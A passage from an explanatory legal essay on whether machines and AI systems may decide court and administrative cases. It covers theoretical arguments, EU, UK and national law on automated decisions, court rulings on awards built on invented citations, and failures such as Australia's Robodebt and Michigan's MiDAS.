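Appeal courts depend on the lower courts for material, which is a problem for the idea of keeping human judges on appeal and letting machines handle routine cases below. Most cases don't change the law, and a claim for an unpaid bill doesn't need a judge who can rethink the law of contract. But when trial judges disagree about a new problem, the appeal court can see that the law is unclear and compare several worked-out answers. It would lose this if one model decided every case in the same way. Katz and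 Zamir found that language models vary far less than people do. They regard consistency as generally a virtue, but also discuss the shortcomings of this kind of uniformity.

A court could recreate some of that disagreement by running several models or by asking one model for the best argument on each side. No one knows whether that would bring up the cases that ought to change the law. For now, the argument clearly supports keeping human appeal judges, and gives some support to having people decide new or disputed questions in the lower courts.

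### The case for accepting the machine

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, made the best-known case for machine judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposed a test in which expert readers compare opinions by a machine with opinions by human judges, without knowing which are which. If they find the machine's opinions at least as persuasive as those of an average judge, he thinks society should accept the machine as a judge. It doesn't matter to him whether the machine understands anything, because people can't directly observe a human judge's thinking either and have to assess her by what she writes.

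This was a thought experiment at the time, but some lawyers have since tried something like it. Cox quotes Adam Unikowsky, who gave Claude real court briefs and concluded that it was "fully capable of acting as a Supreme Court Justice right now". Cox also cites James Grimmelmann and colleagues, who disagree that language models are already good enough to help judges with interpretation.

Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, objects that a system can present the facts, summarise the evidence and state the law like a judge without doing what a judge does. That objection alone wouldn't trouble Volokh, who argues that a good enough opinion is all anyone can ask for. But his test also has two practical problems. The first is that panel members who see only the opinion can't tell what it omits from the case file, so they would need the evidence and the briefs as well. The second problem is that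 a good language model could write a persuasive opinion for either side. If both opinions passed, the test would show that the model writes well, but not which side should win.

Volokh could reply that if experts would accept both opinions, the law allows both results. That may be right, but someone still has to choose between them, and the test gives no reason to let the machine do it.

Huq goes further than Volokh. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he concluded that no principle supports a general right to a human decision, and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The machine would need a low error rate and would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. Suppose officers get 5 per cent of 100,000 claims wrong and a machine would get 3 per cent wrong. Using officers would lead to 2,000 more wrong decisions, and the people harmed might reasonably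 ask what they gained from having a human decide.

Huq also thinks that rules written into code can protect people from favouritism, because the agency commits to them before it knows who will apply. But as Cox reads him, he accepts that a person may sometimes have evidence about an individual that the machine lacks, and that decisions with a moral element may still need people. He also points out that people build and maintain every such system, so the real choice is when they get involved.

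### When nobody knows what a better decision is

Cox calls Huq's position a "Better Decision Argument" and thinks it has a gap, because somebody must decide what "better" means to build the better machine, and that person may have the same doubts as the judge in Turner's case. Cox gives two reasons why it would be a mistake to resolve those doubts by programming the machine to follow the most plausible theory of the law.

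Suppose a machine's designers are 51 per cent confident in a theory that allows a ruling for either side, and 49 per cent confident in one that allows only a ruling for the claimant. A judge who considers both theories will rule for the claimant, which both allow. A machine built on only the first theory might rule for the defendant, creating a 49 per cent risk of error for no benefit.

The machine would also ignore how much is at stake. Suppose the designers are 90 per cent sure of a theory that favours the defendant and treats a ruling for the claimant as a small mistake. The other theory has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and treats a ruling for the defendant as a disaster. If a small mistake costs 1 and a disaster costs 100, a ruling for the claimant has an expected cost of 0.9 and a ruling for the defendant has an expected cost of 10. The machine would still rule for the defendant.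 (The figures make this look easier than it is, since Cox warns that rival theories often share no common scale on which to compare their mistakes.)

Both sides can draw on Cox. Defenders of machines no longer need to worry that human judges explain their decisions better, but defenders of human judges can reply that nobody is entitled to call the machine's decision better while its designers are unsure what they wanted it to achieve.

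Cox thinks the important choice is whether to settle these doubts once, for a whole class of cases, or to face them again in each case. Designers of self-driving cars have to settle them in advance, because there is no time to debate them while the car is moving. Courts may exist partly to work through the hard cases. Cox doesn't claim to know the general answer, and notes that some engineers are trying to build systems that can recognise their own uncertainty about people's goals.

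This argument rules out less automation than it might seem to. Every statute settles a disputed question in advance for thousands of people, including some whom it treats badly, and few people think that makes legislation irrational. Once a legislature has openly chosen a rule for counting wages, applying it with software doesn't hide any uncertainty. The argument is strong when no one with authority has chosen a rule, and a programmer or supplier would be choosing it instead.

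### Do people think machines are less fair?

A court needs people to accept its decisions, so it matters whether they would accept a machine's. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges. They rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some comparisons, they rated proceedings before an AI judge with these features about as fair as those before a human judge without them.

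Surprisingly, the gap seemed to come mostly from beliefs that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough, and less from a feeling that a machine couldn't listen or understand. If so, people might accept a machine once they had good evidence that it was accurate, which is the situation this debate assumes.

Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) also found in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* that people trusted human judges more than algorithms, even though they expected algorithms to be cheaper and faster. Trust in the algorithm was especially low for emotionally complex cases, so the public may accept more automation for a parking fine than for a custody dispute.

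People seem less worried about machines that help judges with their research. In a nationally representative survey in Kenya, *The Rule of Law or Robots* found that people considered it no less legitimate for a judge to rely on legal research by a computer than by a human assistant. The judge still made the decision in both cases, so the survey can't show what Kenyans would think of a machine that replaced the judge.

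All these studies asked about imaginary cases. Someone who has just lost her home because of an AI judge's ruling might feel differently from someone who reads about such a case in a survey. A procedure can also seem fair without being fair, and if a person's involvement makes people accept bad decisions more readily, that is a reason to be careful about relying on it.

### What each argument asks for

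Some of the arguments require a person in every case, while others require one only on appeal or only to write the rules that the machine applies. They also differ on whether nominal review, in which a person signs the decision with little scrutiny, would be enough.

| Argument | Where it needs a person | Is a signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Every case, or an appeal that is easy to bring | No |
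| Responsibility | Control of the rules, and single cases only if the person can really change the outcome | No |
| Authority | Every case, unless legislation allows otherwise | Yes |
| Reciprocity | Every case in which the state punishes someone | No |
| Development of the law | Appeals, and new questions in lower courts | No |
| Uncertainty about values | Cases that raise a choice nobody has openly made | No |
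| Better decisions (Huq) | Control of the rules | No, since it adds nothing |

A signature alone satisfies only one argument in the table, authority, because that argument concerns whose act the decision legally is. It might also satisfy public opinion, as long as the public doesn't know how little the reviewer does. But an official who never reads the file can't notice the kidney donor, and a judge who is a citizen like the defendant still hasn't put herself in his place if she never considers his position.

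*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a model of judging in which software helps to write the opinion while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control", meaning control over what the court accepts as true and well reasoned. This arrangement could satisfy every argument in the table for a human decision-maker if the judge really has that control, but if she has it only formally, the machine makes the decision and she just signs it.

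Nominal human review can make it harder to hold an agency responsible than no review at all. If an officer signs each letter, the agency can blame the officer when the software is wrong, which it couldn't do if it openly let the software decide. If the agency can't give officers enough time to read the files, claimants might be better off if it admitted that the software decides and spent the officers' salaries on an appeal process that people could use.

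## What does the law require, and when does it count a decision as human?

A claimant who suspects that nobody read her file can sometimes challenge the decision on that ground alone, even if the result is correct. In the European Union, she would probably start with data protection law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes by itself. If the law or a contract assigned the decision to a particular official, judge or arbitrator, she could also argue that that person had no right to delegate it to software.

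### Bans on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it applies even if the person never objects.

Article 22's ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Benefit and tax agencies would usually need the third exception, so a parliament can authorise much of the automation that would otherwise be banned. Police and criminal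 courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The overpayment officer has the authority, but with 2.4 minutes for each file she could hardly consider all the data.

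The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this kind of review in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and it said that staff in Kraków had investigated each case. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained how qualified they were.

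Later that year the Court of Justice considered an earlier stage, the score that a human decision-maker receives before deciding. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but kept the details secret and argued that any decision was the bank's.

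The court ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The court reasoned that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, the woman could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the score worked.

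This is why the ruling can apply even when a person signs the decision. If a bank employee signs a refusal that the score had already settled, the law can treat the score as the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose officers almost always accept a program's result.

It is hard to measure whether an official relies "strongly" on a program, because even one who checks every file will agree with an accurate program almost every time. A court would need to know what the official does when the program is wrong.

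In February 2025 the Court of Justice strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. It held that the organisation must explain how it actually used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough.

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. At present a loan applicant can argue that a bank doesn't need software to refuse her, because its staff could read the application. The proposal would remove that argument, but it takes effect only if the European Parliament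 and the member states' governments adopt it.

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

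The Act also changes what a claimant gains by proving that no human was meaningfully involved. Organisations may now make most important decisions by machine, as long as they tell the people affected, listen to their objections and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In most cases, proof that the officer only signed the machine's decision would entitle a British claimant to these safeguards, but would not in itself make the decision unlawful.

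### Duties to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the court or agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

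Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires suppliers to provide the system in a form that helps users stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness will probably help only a little, since explaining the typical errors to the students in Skitka's study reduced one kind but not the other. A supplier that puts a good warning in its manual may satisfy this part of the Act without much changing what a tired officer does.

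Under the EU AI Act, court software is high-risk if it is meant to help a judge research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Similar tools for mediation and arbitration are also high-risk, as are systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A program that only follows rules written by people generally doesn't count as AI under the Act, so the Act may not cover the fixed calculation behind an overpayment notice.

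Removing names from judgments is not high-risk, nor are other purely administrative jobs. An exception also covers systems that do a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome, unless they profile people. A supplier might claim this exception for a tool that summarises files, but in the overpayment case, a summary was enough to lead the officer to the wrong decision.

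The Act's introduction states that the final decision in court must remain a "human-driven activity". That passage guides interpretation, and no binding article repeats it. The binding duties concern a person's ability to oversee the system, but don't guarantee that the person does so.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the court and benefit systems described here is 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 22 of the privacy law.

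### Who may decide

In some countries, whether a decision can be fully automated depends on the type of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a decision entirely by machine, but only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Under a rule like this, software could work out that a claimant owes £225, but an official would have to decide whether to waive the debt. Under Canada's directive, the need for a human depends instead on how much the decision could affect people.

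The German rule is based on the idea that an official is of limited use when the law leaves nothing to decide. An official with no discretion couldn't have helped the kidney donor. But a person may still be needed to establish the facts, so German agencies that use automatic decisions must take account of any relevant facts someone reports that the software would have missed. Under the tax rules, for example, an entry in the free-text box on a return is a reason for an official to look at the return.

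Since 1978, French law has barred courts from basing a ruling that assesses someone's conduct on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of their personality. The rule is both narrower and stricter than a ban on robot judges, though people often describe it that way. It probably doesn't affect a program that calculates interest on an unpaid invoice. But because it doesn't contain the word "solely", a judge who bases a sentence on a personality score could break the rule even if she has thought carefully about the case.

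French agencies have more freedom than courts. They may automate decisions about individuals if they can explain in detail how the program works. In 2018 the Constitutional Council ruled that an agency may not automate these decisions with a program that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval, because the agency could not explain those rules.

The question reached the Italian courts after the education ministry used software to assign teaching posts in a national recruitment drive. The software sent some schoolteachers far from home and gave the places they wanted to lower-ranked colleagues, and nobody could tell them why. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in judgment 2270 of 2019.

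The court did not object to automation itself, and thought it suited large numbers of standard decisions. But it treated the algorithm as a kind of administrative act, so the people affected must be able to learn how it works and a judge must be able to review it. The court held that software can't exercise discretion, so officials must exercise it when they design the program. In another case that December, it added that a person must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it. A 2025 law on AI reserves all decisions about the interpretation of the law, the facts and the evidence for Italian judges.

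An Australian court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. Mr Pintarich owed income tax and interest. In 2014 a tax officer entered some details into a computer system, which produced a letter from a template. The letter offered to accept about A$839,000, including the interest. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

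The Federal Court ruled two to one against the taxpayer in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion by thinking about it, and some outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had never considered whether to cancel the interest, so there was no decision for the letter to express, and it did not bind the tax office. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, reasoning that agencies increasingly make decisions without human thought and that the legal meaning of "decision" must change to reflect this.

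Kerr had the better argument about fairness, since the majority's rule allowed an agency to benefit from its own inattention. The rule could also leave people with nothing to appeal if a court decides that their refusal letter was not a decision either. Legislation can avoid the problem by attributing the machine's output to a person. Australia's Migration Act, for example, treats certain decisions by an approved computer program as the minister's own. Such a provision did nothing for people who received debt notices under Robodebt, the country's automated welfare scheme, because their main complaint was that the debts were unlawful.

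### Judges and arbitrators who hand over the work

When a contract or a law names the person who must decide, that person generally can't pass the decision to someone else. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court applied this rule to software in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). It set aside an award by an arbitrator, a private judge the two sides had chosen. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

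A care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for a period in which it received no payment. Its contract gave it 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement, but it sent the notice nearly three years after the health body's final refusal. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. To support his view of the law, he cited an article that nobody could find and four rulings that did not exist.

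Quebec law doesn't let judges review whether an award was right on the merits, so Justice Martin Sheehan asked whether the arbitrator had followed the agreed procedure. The parties had picked the arbitrator from a list of ten names and were entitled to expect that he would decide the case himself. Sheehan also pointed out that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. On this view, writing the reasons is part of deciding. An arbitrator may use research assistants and clerks, but he must keep responsibility for the text.

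The health body objected that there was no expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan replied that a civil court requires only proof on the balance of probabilities. Since all the legal authorities the arbitrator relied on were false, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

The blog Administrative Law Matters calls this a basic problem of sub-delegation, which seems right as a statement of the rule. It is less certain that the arbitrator actually delegated the decision. The false citations are strong evidence that he didn't check them, but he could still have read the file, decided that the claim was late, and asked a program to supply the footnotes. Sheehan himself found that contracts can validly require notice within a set time, so the award's conclusion was at least defensible.

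Sheehan concluded that the breach still mattered because the false rulings were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that the arbitrator would have reconsidered if he had checked them. Sheehan added that a minor use of AI, or an error on a less important point, might not justify the same result.

South African law has a similar rule about human assistants. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitrator's award as a trainee lawyer in 1999. The losing side complained that the arbitrator had delegated his job. The Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed to an assistant, and the arbitrator had directed and reworked the draft. The court held that the test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Milo notes that parties can consent to a bigger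 role for software, as they do when they use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

Litigants in a public court don't choose their judge in this way. In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move two children from their private school to a cheaper one. An acting judge, a lawyer who sits as a judge temporarily, refused. He later ordered that the children stay at the school while the father tried to appeal. In the judgment for that later order, some citations led to the wrong case, some quotations combined passages from different judgments, and one cited case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, did not exist.

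Three judges heard the father's challenge and dismissed it on 31 July 2026. Two thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Justice Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the discrepancies. The parties counted 11, although her table has 12 rows. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not had a chance to explain.

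Opperman therefore discussed delegation only as a hypothetical. If she could have concluded that a machine had really made the decision, she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. "Judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent," she wrote. She then reconsidered the application using real law and reached the same result as the acting judge. She also sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate him.

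India's Supreme Court had taken a much harder line four weeks earlier in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). A company law tribunal had relied on six precedents in an insolvency case. Three did not exist, and the other three were real judgments that did not contain the passages the tribunal had quoted. The bank's lawyers had not supplied any of the six, and an appeal tribunal had repeated the list without noticing the errors.

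The Supreme Court held that a ruling based on material invented by AI is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Courts must set it aside even if the material had no effect on the outcome.

| Case | False material | Did the court find that AI was involved? | What happened to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, April 2026 | One article and four rulings, the award's only legal support | Yes, on the balance of probabilities | Set aside, with a new arbitrator |
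| India, 2 July 2026 | Six precedents, each invented or wrongly quoted | Yes | Set aside, whatever effect the material had |
| South Africa, 31 July 2026 | At least 11 faulty references, including an invented case | No | Upheld |

The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but the parties bear the consequences when a judge fails to do so. Someone who deserved to win could lose a sound judgment because of one unnecessary footnote. In the South African case, the same rule would have set aside the order that kept two children in their school halfway through the year. Opperman's approach seems better where the higher court has the power to decide the matter again. The Quebec court lacked that power and could only uphold the award or set it aside.

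### Guidance for courts

Guidance usually sets out the same principle without a penalty. The Canadian Judicial Council, which the Quebec Superior Court quoted, tells judges that they can't delegate decisions to a computer program, however capable it is. The Council of Europe's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) includes a principle called "under user control", which means that judges should be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a program's result at any time, and should not be bound by that result. Litigants are users too, and should be told in clear language whether the program's answer is binding and that they have a right to go to court.

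UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (December 2025) also include human oversight as a principle. Opperman says her court refers new acting judges to UNESCO's work and to British guidance because South Africa has no guidance of its own yet. The court's training also warns these judges not to rely on AI for citations, but the warning did not prevent the errors in the school case, whatever their cause.

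The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) were open for public comment until 15 July 2026 and were still a draft when the court gave its insolvency ruling. They define "human in the loop" as a process in which people must review and verify the output and always make the final decision. Under the draft, a judge who uses AI is solely accountable for the result, even if the output was invented (a "hallucination") or nobody can explain how the program works. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) reports that the draft also bans judicial decisions made solely by an algorithm.

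However, the draft lets an official skip the verification if he records his reasons in writing. Skipping it is risky for legal citations, because under the Supreme Court's July ruling one invented precedent would cancel the whole decision. Some Indian courts restrict AI much more. ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026) reports that the Gujarat High Court has banned AI from legal reasoning and from drafting orders and judgments.

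### What a court can observe

All these tests depend on how a person made a decision, but a court usually sees only the signature, the reasons and the file. It seldom learns how long anyone spent reading, or whether the judge had made up her mind before she saw the draft.

Judges have therefore used indirect evidence. In the SCHUFA case, they relied on the fact that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal, and in the Uber case, on what the company could not explain about its staff. Canada's Federal Court has rejected complaints about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays information from visa applications. The Quebec Superior Court read those rulings as finding, on the evidence, that an officer had decided each case. The immigration department also states that its officers always review all the information. That statement may describe its policy, but it is weak evidence of what one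 officer did with a particular file.

It is even harder to ask judges and arbitrators how they reached a decision. Their deliberations are confidential, partly to prevent other people from influencing the result, but this also makes it difficult to find out whether software influenced it. Opperman thought it would be improper even to discuss the errors privately with the acting judge.

Computer logs could help show whether a person really reviewed a decision. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Depending on what a system records, a log might show that an officer approved a refusal 20 seconds after she opened it, which would be hard to reconcile with a careful review. A log that shows the file open for an hour would prove much less, because she might have been doing something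 else. Logs kept for only six months may also be gone by the time an appellant learns that software was involved.

False citations are easier to find than any of this, and they exposed the problems in Quebec, Mumbai and Johannesburg. But they are better evidence of whether someone checked the references than of whether that person decided the case. An arbitrator who carefully decides a case himself but lets a poor program add the references could lose his award. Another could let a better program decide the whole dispute, sign what it writes without opening the file, and still issue an award with only real citations.

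## Where have machines been allowed to decide, and what happened?

Courts seldom find out how much of a decision a machine made, but some agencies have openly automated routine decisions without human involvement. The best documented case is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded that people repay benefits. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, spent almost a year working out what went wrong.

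### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office knows what each employer paid, but often only for the whole tax year. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview, which describes how the welfare department compared the two. When a computer found a discrepancy, the department told the recipient to explain it online. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the gap or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly between the fortnights and recalculated her benefit.

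Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job and correctly receives A$500 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and the software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. On that income her benefit would have been A$50. The software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. A 10 per cent penalty could bring the demand to A$6,435.

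Some people confirmed the employer's figure because it was correct for the year. Nobody had warned them that the department would average it.

Before Robodebt, the department used tax data only to choose which files to check. Officers reviewed about 20,000 a year, concentrating on those with the largest discrepancies. They read the file and contacted the recipient, and if that didn't settle the matter, they required the employer to give more detail about the payments. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find this evidence themselves, sometimes for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department also deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people got in touch.

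From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Several people outside the process noticed the problem. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal later cancelled individual debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme, but reported in April 2017 that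 its debts were accurate given the information available.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that they could not prove a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Because the government cancelled every debt that rested even partly on averaging, some of these people had owed money. The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

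Compensation has taken much longer than the refunds. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, and individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) suggested fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for many people who had paid averaged debts. It also allowed people to claim if a debt had contributed to the death of someone close to them.

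The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted agencies that automate decisions to explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review and let independent experts examine their rules. It also asked the government to consider a body that could audit such systems. It did not recommend that an official approve every automated decision.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

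Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and accused people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used a system called MiDAS to look for claimants who seemed to have worked while receiving benefits. In many cases, with no staff involved, the system found fraud and set the penalty, which could be four times the overpayment. Claimants who sued in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* said the system sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used, then treated their silence as evidence of fraud.

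Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases, and that the state reviewed some of them and found the system had been wrong 93 per cent of the time. The Associated Press (2017) says this rate applied to findings the computer had made, and mentions the review separately from a critical audit of the agency. The 93 per cent is therefore best described as the result of a state review of part of the caseload, not as an audited error rate.

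The agency also reviewed about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had re-examined 14,454 of them by May 2017 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. If a claimant earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job, averaging would make it look as though she had earned an unreported $500 a week during the eight weeks she was unemployed.

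The staff may have seen different kinds of cases, so the gap between 93 and 47.5 per cent doesn't measure how much they helped. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was honest, because the agency reversed findings based on averages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. But an agency hasn't proved fraud if it can't show in which weeks someone worked.

### Why tax is easier

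Employers' annual wage totals were the wrong figures for calculating a fortnightly benefit, but they cause much less trouble in a tax office, because income tax generally depends on what a person earned in the whole year.

Germany has let its tax offices issue fully automated assessments since 2017. Software compares a taxpayer's return with what employers, insurers and others have reported, and a risk-management system picks out the returns that an official should examine. Section 88(5) of the tax code also requires officials to check a random selection of returns, lets them take any other case out of the automated process, and requires the authorities to review the risk-management system regularly. The random checks can reveal mistakes in returns that the software did not flag.

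A taxpayer who disagrees can object for free within a month, and the tax office must then reconsider the whole assessment. She usually has the documents because she has just used them to fill in the return, whereas a Robodebt recipient often had to reconstruct her earnings from years before.

Automated tax assessment in Germany has had no known failure on the scale of Robodebt, but some errors may go unnoticed because people rarely object to a tax bill that is too low.

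### Estonia's robot judge

Courts have automated less than some press reports suggest. The Estonian plan that Crootof cited came from a 2019 *Wired* report about a "robot judge". In February 2022, Estonia's justice ministry published a correction titled *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. The ministry said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition for one, although the ministry was looking for procedural steps to automate.

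Estonia has a fast electronic procedure for small debts, called a payment order. The creditor fills in a form online, and the court sends the claim to the debtor, who normally has 15 days to pay or object. If the debtor does neither, the court can issue an enforceable order without a hearing. German courts process similar orders by machine and must warn the debtor that nobody has checked whether the creditor is entitled to the money.

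Under both payment orders and Robodebt, a person who doesn't respond is held to owe the money. But a debtor who objects to a payment order doesn't have to prove anything, and a creditor who still wants the money has to make a case in ordinary proceedings. A Robodebt recipient who disputed the figure still had a debt unless she could produce evidence that the department accepted.

This makes payment orders suitable for automation even though the software does not assess who is right. The procedure sends only the disputed claims to a judge. It fails people who never see the letter or are too frightened to answer it, so it depends heavily on how the court delivers its notices.

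### Drafting tools in Frankfurt and Taiwan

Two other systems that people call robot judges were designed to help with drafting. Frankfurt's local court, which receives thousands of claims from airline passengers, has tested with IBM a program called Frauke. It extracts details such as the flight and the length of the delay from the documents, then suggests passages from the court's earlier judgments. The judge decides the case and chooses the passages.

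European law makes flight-delay claims unusually repetitive. A passenger who arrives at least three hours late is usually entitled to a fixed sum based on the flight's distance. But the airline doesn't have to pay if extraordinary circumstances caused the delay and it took all reasonable measures. Software can easily calculate the distance, but a judge may have to hear evidence about whether the airline could have found another crew.

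In 2023, Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the country's courts, announced a more ambitious tool that would draft whole judgments in cases of drunk driving and of helping fraudsters, for example by lending them a bank account. The Judicial Yuan said that judges would still decide guilt and the sentence. That nominally puts the tool at the same level of automation as Frauke, but it leaves the judge much less to write because it drafts the complete criminal judgment.

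### An AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that runs private dispute resolution, goes further than either court. Its AI arbitrator, which it announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), is open only to two-party construction disputes where both parties have opted in and don't need a hearing.

In each case, the parties submit their documents, and the AI summarizes each side's arguments. The parties check and confirm the summary. The system then works out a result and drafts an award. It learned to do this from the association's past construction awards and from examples labelled by experts. A human arbitrator reviews the reasoning, revises the draft if necessary, and signs it.

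The parties' check improves on a judge's unaided review of a summary because the parties already know the file and have money at stake. A builder will probably notice if the account of her case leaves out her main argument. She may be less able to spot a legal mistake in the award, which only the arbitrator checks before it becomes final.

Unlike the parties in Quebec, who had chosen an arbitrator to decide the case himself, these parties also know in advance that software will write the draft. But they agreed to a process in which a person reviews the reasoning, and they would not get that if the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it.

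The American Arbitration Association's *AAA Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator* (2026) shows that in March the service still covered only construction cases, though the association expected to expand it later in the year. The association says the service makes disputes faster and cheaper to resolve, but neither announcement gives a figure for savings or for the number of cases decided.

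In March the association also introduced a simulator that lets one party submit its side of a dispute and see a non-binding decision based on the same kind of analysis. The simulator could persuade someone with a hopeless case to settle. It might also let a party rewrite its argument until the simulated decision is in its favor, and then file that version.

### Vos's proposal

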